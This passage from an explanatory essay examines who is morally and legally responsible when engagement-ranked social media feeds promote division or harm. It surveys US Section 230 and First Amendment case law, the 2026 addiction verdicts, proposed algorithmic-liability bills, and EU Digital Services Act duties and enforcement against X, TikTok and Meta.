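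A team that sets one weight has less responsibility, but still some. Its members raise the reply weight because their target is more replies, and they assume that another team checks for harm. They are responsible for launching the change without asking what it would promote, even though other employees would have chosen the same number. They are more responsible if they could have found out with a simple test, but they are not responsible for everything the feed does. Whoever gave them that target and assigned nobody to check for harm is more responsible than they are.

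A user who picks a feed labeled "Outrage" from a menu has made an informed choice and has little reason to complain about becoming angry. But the user's consent does not cover harm to others. If the feed leads the user to harass strangers, the user is to blame for the harassment, and the company is still responsible for offering the feed, particularly if it could foresee that the feed would direct crowds at individuals. The company has a better defense than one that makes the same feed the default, because it showed the feed only to people who asked for it.

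In the final case, a firm tunes its feed to divide people. Its owner may want a divided country for political reasons, or may have found that people scroll for longer when they are hostile to each other. Either way, the firm intends division, as an end or as a means, so the doctrine of double effect does not excuse it. The firm deserves more blame than a careless competitor that does the same damage, although a careless firm with a billion users could easily do more harm than a malicious one with a million. Outsiders might struggle to tell the two firms apart, because their published weights could be identical. The evidence of intent would be in staff messages and in which test results staff treated as good news.

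## Legal responsibility for what a feed promotes

In much of the United States, a company that deliberately tuned its feed to divide people might be as hard to sue as one whose feed divided them by accident. Under the main federal law, liability depends on whose speech caused the harm, and the company's intentions often make no difference. Courts therefore have to decide whether ranking is the platform's own conduct or part of publishing what other people write. European Union law mostly avoids this question by requiring the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their ranking.

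### What Section 230 protects

In 1995 a New York court treated Prodigy, an early online service, as the publisher of a defamatory message that a user had posted, because Prodigy screened and edited its message boards. A service that screened nothing would have counted as a distributor, like a bookshop, and been liable only if it knew what the message said, so the ruling penalized companies for trying to moderate.

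Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which Congress passed in 1996, forbids courts to treat an online service as "the publisher or speaker" of any information provided by someone else. Courts have read it broadly. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a federal appeals court held that it protected America Online, which was accused of taking too long to remove false messages after the victim complained. A service therefore doesn't lose the protection by knowing about a harmful post.

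Section 230 doesn't protect a company from claims over material it helped to create. It also doesn't block every claim in which a post played some part. Amazon, for example, could not use the law against a claim that it had sold a defective product, even though another company had written the listing. People who sue over feeds often try to use this exception by describing the ranking algorithm as a defective product.

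Platforms have a second defense in the First Amendment, which protects most speech, including most racist and hateful opinions. If ranking is the platform's own speech, the First Amendment might protect it even though Section 230 may not.

### Suits over terrorist attacks

*Force v. Facebook* (2019) arose from attacks in Israel by Hamas, the Palestinian militant group. Victims and their relatives alleged that Facebook had given Hamas a platform and used algorithms to show its posts to people likely to be interested. The federal appeals court in New York ruled for Facebook. It reasoned that publishers have always arranged material and matched it with readers, and that doing this with software does not make Facebook a creator of the material.

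Judge Robert Katzmann dissented in part. He argued that when Facebook analyzes a user's data and suggests a friend or a group, it sends a message of its own.

The Supreme Court heard two similar cases in 2023. In *Twitter v. Taamneh*, the family of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub accused Twitter, Google and Facebook of aiding terrorism. The Court unanimously rejected the claim without relying on Section 230. Aiding an attack requires knowing and substantial help, and the companies' algorithms had matched Islamic State's posts with interested users as they did any other posts. The Court suggested that a platform that deliberately promoted one terrorist group might be liable.

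In *Gonzalez v. Google*, relatives of a student killed in the 2015 Paris attacks sued over YouTube's recommendations of Islamic State videos. The Supreme Court agreed to decide whether Section 230 covers recommendations. After its ruling in *Taamneh*, it found that the family had little chance of winning anyway and sent the case back without deciding that question.

*Taamneh* makes it hard to sue a company for aiding terrorism because its feed is designed to maximize engagement. Applying the same formula to every post is evidence that the company did not single out a group to help, even if the formula regularly favors that group's posts.

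### Ranking as the platform's own speech

*Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) concerned challenges to Florida and Texas laws that restricted large platforms' power to remove or demote posts. The states had passed the laws partly because conservatives believed that the platforms were silencing them. The Supreme Court returned both cases to the lower courts for a fuller analysis. Justice Elena Kagan also wrote for the majority that choosing other people's speech for a compilation and organizing it "is expressive activity of its own".

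The Court said in a footnote that it was not considering feeds whose algorithms respond only to users' behavior, without any content standards. That exclusion may or may not cover engagement-ranked feeds. X's predictions come from users' behavior, but its staff decide how much each prediction counts, and they filter out spam and violent posts.

Weeks later, in *Anderson v. TikTok*, a federal appeals court in Philadelphia relied on *Moody* to rule against a platform. TikTok's For You page had recommended a "Blackout Challenge" video to a ten-year-old girl, who died after trying the challenge. The court reasoned that if a platform's ranking is its own expression under the First Amendment, Section 230 does not protect the recommendation, because that law covers only information from someone else. The ruling allowed her mother's suit to continue but did not find TikTok liable. *Anderson, Algorithms,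 and Section 230 After NetChoice* describes the sequence as an initial victory for speech that led to a risk of greater liability.

### The Charleston shooting

Courts then faced two suits that blamed recommendations for racist killings. Dylann Roof murdered nine people at a Black church in Charleston, South Carolina, in June 2015. One victim was the Reverend Clementa Pinckney, whose daughter alleged that Facebook's software had promoted divisive material to maximize engagement and helped radicalize Roof. Her complaint cited Facebook's 2016 research on how people came to join extremist groups.

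The plaintiff in *M.P. v. Meta Platforms Inc* (2025) lost in the Fourth Circuit. The majority held that she could not show the algorithm was dangerous without showing that it favored one type of content over another, so her claim concerned publishing regardless of how she labeled it. The judges compared Facebook to a newspaper that puts the stories most likely to sell copies at the top of its front page.

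The comparison supports the view that ranking is a form of publishing, but also shows how unusual Section 230 is. A newspaper can be sued for a defamatory letter it prints, while a platform that promotes the same letter usually can't.

Judge Allison Rushing agreed that Section 230 protected the feed, but she would have let part of the suit continue. In her view, a label such as "Groups You Should Join" is Facebook's own statement. The majority answered that the complaint never alleged that Roof saw those words, and it expressed no opinion on whether such recommendations are protected.

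The majority also found too little evidence of cause, because the complaint did not say how long Roof spent on Facebook or connect his use of it to the murders. Rushing thought the plaintiff had probably alleged enough to obtain evidence from the company. A plaintiff whose case ends early rarely sees the internal records that might show what the ranking did.

The Supreme Court ended the case on 6 October 2025 by declining to hear it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Rejects Bid to Sue Meta Over Church Shooting* (2025). The refusal does not endorse the lower court's view of Section 230. Meta (2025) had pointed out in its brief opposing the appeal that the claims also failed under South Carolina law.

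### The Buffalo shooting

On 14 May 2022 a teenager killed ten Black people at a supermarket in Buffalo, New York. Survivors and victims' relatives sued several platforms, alleging that the companies had designed addictive products. They conceded that the racist posts the killer had read were lawful speech.

In *Patterson v Meta Platforms, Inc* (Appellate Division, Fourth Department, 2025), the majority rejected that distinction, following *Force* and *M.P.* and rejecting *Anderson*. The majority argued that if ranking turned users' posts into the platform's own speech, platforms would be liable for every defamatory post they recommended, which would defeat the purpose of Section 230.

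The majority added that the companies would win even under *Anderson*, because the First Amendment would then protect their ranking. It called this a "Heads I Win, Tails You Lose" position for the platforms. *Moody* had left open whether that protection covers feeds that respond solely to users' behavior. The majority said these feeds did more than that, because the complaints alleged that the companies chose material to maximize the gunman's engagement. That reasoning is debatable, since software maximizes engagement largely by predicting behavior.

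*Social media firms not liable for the 2022 Buffalo mass shooting* (Peltz, 2026) reports that New York's highest court dismissed the claims by four votes to three on 23 November 2026. The court dismissed the claims against Meta, Google and Reddit on causation rather than Section 230, holding that the murders were too extraordinary to be a foreseeable result of how the companies had designed their platforms. It dismissed the claims against Discord, Twitch, Amazon and 4chan under Section 230.

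The ruling is narrower than the result suggests. *NY's Highest Court Says Social Media Services Aren't Liable for Buffalo Shooting* (Goldman, 2026) describes an unsigned, six-paragraph majority opinion limited to cases in which the alleged addiction harmed someone other than the plaintiff. Judge Caitlin Halligan supplied the fourth vote for the ruling, but she agreed with the three dissenters that the plaintiffs had properly alleged "tortiously designed addictive products", so a majority of the judges accepted that part of the case.

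Halligan joined the majority because the gunman had planned extensively and because she knew of no court that had held provocative content to be the legal cause of a violent crime. She also worried that liability would have almost no limit if a correlation between social media use and some harmful act were enough to establish it. The experiments on feeds cannot resolve this difficulty, because they measure average changes across hundreds or thousands of people, while a court needs to know what caused one person's act.

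The Knight Institute's *Patterson v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026) summarizes a middle position the institute had urged on the court. Under this position, Section 230 would protect a platform that merely amplifies speech, but not one that contributes to the illegality in some other way. It also would not protect harmful design decisions that are separable from publishing. A high weight on replies would probably remain protected, because it only changes which posts people see.

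### The 2026 trials over harm to minors

Plaintiffs have done better with claims that platforms harmed young users. These cases concern addiction and mental health, not political division.

In the spring of 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harming a young woman who said she had become addicted to their platforms as a child, and awarded her $6 million (Law360, *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*). Meta argued that Section 230 should void the verdict because she was addicted to other people's content, not to the platform (Law360, *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*). On 9 June, the judge refused to overturn the verdict, which MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) says was based on addictive design. Both companies appealed in July (ABC News, *YouTube joins Meta in appealing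 jury verdict over users' social media addiction*, 2026), so a higher court could still reverse it.

The state of New Mexico sued Meta, and a jury ordered the company to pay $375 million for hiding the full extent of the mental health harms its apps caused. A judge later added $567 million, for a total of $942 million, and required measures to protect young users, according to Law360's *Meta Owes Another $567M To Address Harm To NM Kids*.

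Other cases have gone both ways:

- A Florida teenager dropped his suit against Meta in July, days before trial, after YouTube, TikTok and Snap had settled with him (Constantin (2026), in *Meta avoids second social media addiction trial as teenage plaintiff drops case*).
- In August a federal appeals court in California refused to hear an early appeal by Meta. It said that Section 230 can defeat liability but does not give a company immunity from being sued, according to Law360's *Meta Loses Appeal Days Before Social Media Trial Begins*. Companies there may therefore have to go through a trial before they can appeal on this ground.
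- Meta settled with dozens of states on 26 August, though ABC News' *A look at major lawsuits against Meta and other social media companies* (2026) lists litigation that continues elsewhere.
- Another trial, against Meta and Snap, reached jury selection in the fall, according to CBS News' *Jury selection begins in Meta and Snap trial over social media addiction*.
- In November a California appeals court refused to revive negligence and nuisance claims by four school districts (Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits*).

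### Whether a design claim could cover division

A plaintiff could describe a high reply weight as a design defect. The weight applies to every post, whatever opinion it expresses, and the company could lower it. In many states a plaintiff also has to show that a safer design was feasible, and the alternative rankings in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge offer some evidence that one was.

Such a claim would still be much weaker than the Los Angeles one. A lawyer can argue that endless scrolling keeps a child awake whatever the videos contain, but has to point to the posts to show that a feed is divisive, which raises the Section 230 defense again. Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026) objects that even the addiction cases relabel editorial decisions about other people's content as product defects. That criticism applies more strongly to a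 claim about ranking.

The injury is also harder to establish. Courts compensate people for harms such as illness, death or lost income, and feeling one degree colder toward the other party is not that kind of harm. If division does lead to violence, the victim may never have used the platform. Rushing would have dismissed the product liability claim in *M.P.* for that reason. A criminal's own decision can also break the chain of causation, as it did in *Patterson*.

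A deception claim avoids several of these problems because it concerns the company's own statements. In a separate New Mexico case, a jury found that Meta had willfully lied 26 times about subjects including data privacy, hate speech and misinformation, according to Law360's *Meta Lied About Data Privacy, New Mexico Jury Finds*. A judge then ordered the company to pay $25 billion, according to MPR News' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users* (2026). A state could bring the same kind of claim against a platform that denied its ranking promoted hostility when its own research showed that it did. But a company can avoid this liability by saying less, without changing its feed.

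### Bills on algorithmic liability

Congress could settle the dispute over Section 230 by amending the law. The Algorithm Accountability Act, which Senators John Curtis and Mark Kelly introduced in November 2025, would require large platforms to take reasonable care that their recommendation algorithms do not cause foreseeable bodily injury or death, and would let injured people sue platforms that did not. The bill would help plaintiffs like those in Buffalo get past Section 230, though they would still have to prove that the harm was foreseeable and that the platform caused it. It would not cover division that does not lead to physical harm. Senators Dick Durbin and Lindsey Graham proposed repealing Section 230 altogether after two years. Bills from this Congress will lapse if they have not become law by 3 January 2027.

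In 2025 California's legislature passed SB 771, which would have fined large platforms whose algorithms helped to violate state civil rights laws on threats and violence. The fines would have been up to $1 million for an intentional or knowing violation and up to $500,000 for a reckless one. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, calling it premature.

### What the EU's Digital Services Act requires

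The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) defines a recommender system as a fully or partly automated system that a platform uses to suggest information or determine its order or prominence. The definition does not mention AI or learning, so it arguably covers even a chronological feed.

Under Article 27, every platform except those run by the smallest companies must state in its terms the main parameters of its recommender systems. It must explain which criteria matter most and why, and tell users how they can change the parameters. A statement such as "We rank posts by relevance" would not be enough. The article does not require a platform to publish its exact weights.

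Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU have stricter duties. For each recommender system, Article 38 requires them to offer at least one option that does not use profiling, meaning automated analysis of a person's data to predict things such as interests or behavior. The option may be a chronological feed or a list of what is popular nationally, and it need not be the default. What happened when people on X turned ranking off suggests that the option may do little for users who already follow accounts that the ranked feed showed them.

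Article 34 requires these platforms to assess the systemic risks of their services at least once a year, and before launching features likely to have a critical effect on those risks. The risks include negative effects on civic discourse, elections, public security, fundamental rights, minors and mental well-being. Platforms must consider how their recommender systems influence each risk. Article 35 requires them to reduce the risks through reasonable, proportionate and effective measures, which may include changing the algorithm. Article 34 does not name division as a risk, but a feed that rewarded parties for attacking each other would plausibly affect civic discourse.

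The DSA also keeps a limited protection for platforms that host users' posts. A platform is not liable for illegal content unless it knows about the content and fails to act quickly. This resembles the rule for distributors that US courts declined to apply in *Zeran*.

### Enforcement against X, TikTok and Meta

The European Commission, which supervises the largest platforms, can fine them up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover. Its conclusions about ranking have so far been less firm than its conclusions about other matters.

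| Platform | Action concerning ranking | Action on other matters |
|---|---|---|
| X | Investigation into how X manages the risks of its recommender system, extended in January 2026 to its Grok-based ranking | €120 million fine in December 2025 over paid checkmarks, its advertising archive and researchers' access to data |
| TikTok | Preliminary findings in February 2026 (partly) and November 2026 | Preliminary findings on advertising, researchers' access to data and the protection of minors |
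| Meta | Investigation, opened in 2024, that includes its demotion of political posts and "rabbit holes" for minors | Preliminary findings in October 2025 on researchers' access to data, and on reporting illegal content and appealing moderation decisions |

In its February findings, the European Commission objected to TikTok's personalized recommendations, together with endless scrolling and automatic play, as part of an addictive design. In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, published on 6 November 2026, the Commission objects to the ranking itself, because the more a user interacts with one type of video, the more videos like it the feed recommends. The Commission considers this harmful when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image.

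*EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026) reports that officials called the accusation the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommendations. TikTok had identified some of the risks in its own assessments, but the Commission believes it failed to analyze them properly or introduce adequate safeguards. The findings are not final, and TikTok can still contest them.

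The case concerns mental health, but its reasoning could apply to political feeds. Isola (2026) notes in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* that the case has implications for other very large platforms with similar feeds. The Commission also opened an investigation in December 2024 into whether TikTok had managed the risks of its recommender system during Romania's presidential election.

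Enforcement has been slow. The Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie's *EU-Kommission entdeckt bei TikTok das Kaninchenloch* (2026) counts five preliminary findings against TikTok without far-reaching consequences for the company, and argues that the Commission could already intervene. The investigation of Meta shows that enforcement is also difficult. The Commission suspected that Meta had broken the rules by reducing political posts in people's feeds, even though this change might be expected to reduce division.

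### What each approach asks of a designer

| Legal route | What the claimant or regulator must show | Role of intent or knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Aiding terrorism (US) | Substantial help with a terrorist act | The company must have helped knowingly |
| Negligence (US) | A lack of reasonable care that foreseeably caused an injury | Internal warnings help to show that the harm was foreseeable |
| Product liability (US) | A defective design that caused an injury, often with proof that a safer one was feasible | Not always required |
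| Deception (US) | A false or misleading statement | Depends on the state's law; the New Mexico jury found that Meta had lied willfully |
| Systemic risk duties (EU) | A poor risk assessment or inadequate measures | Not required |

Section 230 can block a negligence or product liability claim before a court considers any of this. In *M.P.*, the plaintiff alleged that Facebook had designed its algorithm to recommend harmful content, but she lost. As Rushing noted, the Fourth Circuit reads Section 230 to protect publishing other people's content regardless of what the company knows or intends. Where that reading applies, the moral difference between a malicious designer and a careless one may have no legal effect.

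Under the EU's Digital Services Act, the European Commission can act without identifying a victim or proving that the feed caused a particular injury. This suits harm spread as small changes across millions of people. However, the company writes the first assessment of its own ranking, and the requirement that its measures be "reasonable" leaves much room for argument. Anyone seeking compensation for a breach must still prove damage.

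The two approaches also give companies different incentives to study their feeds. In a US court, an internal report that links a ranking weight to hostility can help a plaintiff, so a cautious lawyer might discourage the company from writing one. In the EU, failing to look for such a link can break the law. In April 2019, Facebook's researchers reported that European parties were writing harsher posts to suit its ranking. If they reported this today, the company would have to consider it in its next risk assessment and decide what to do about it.
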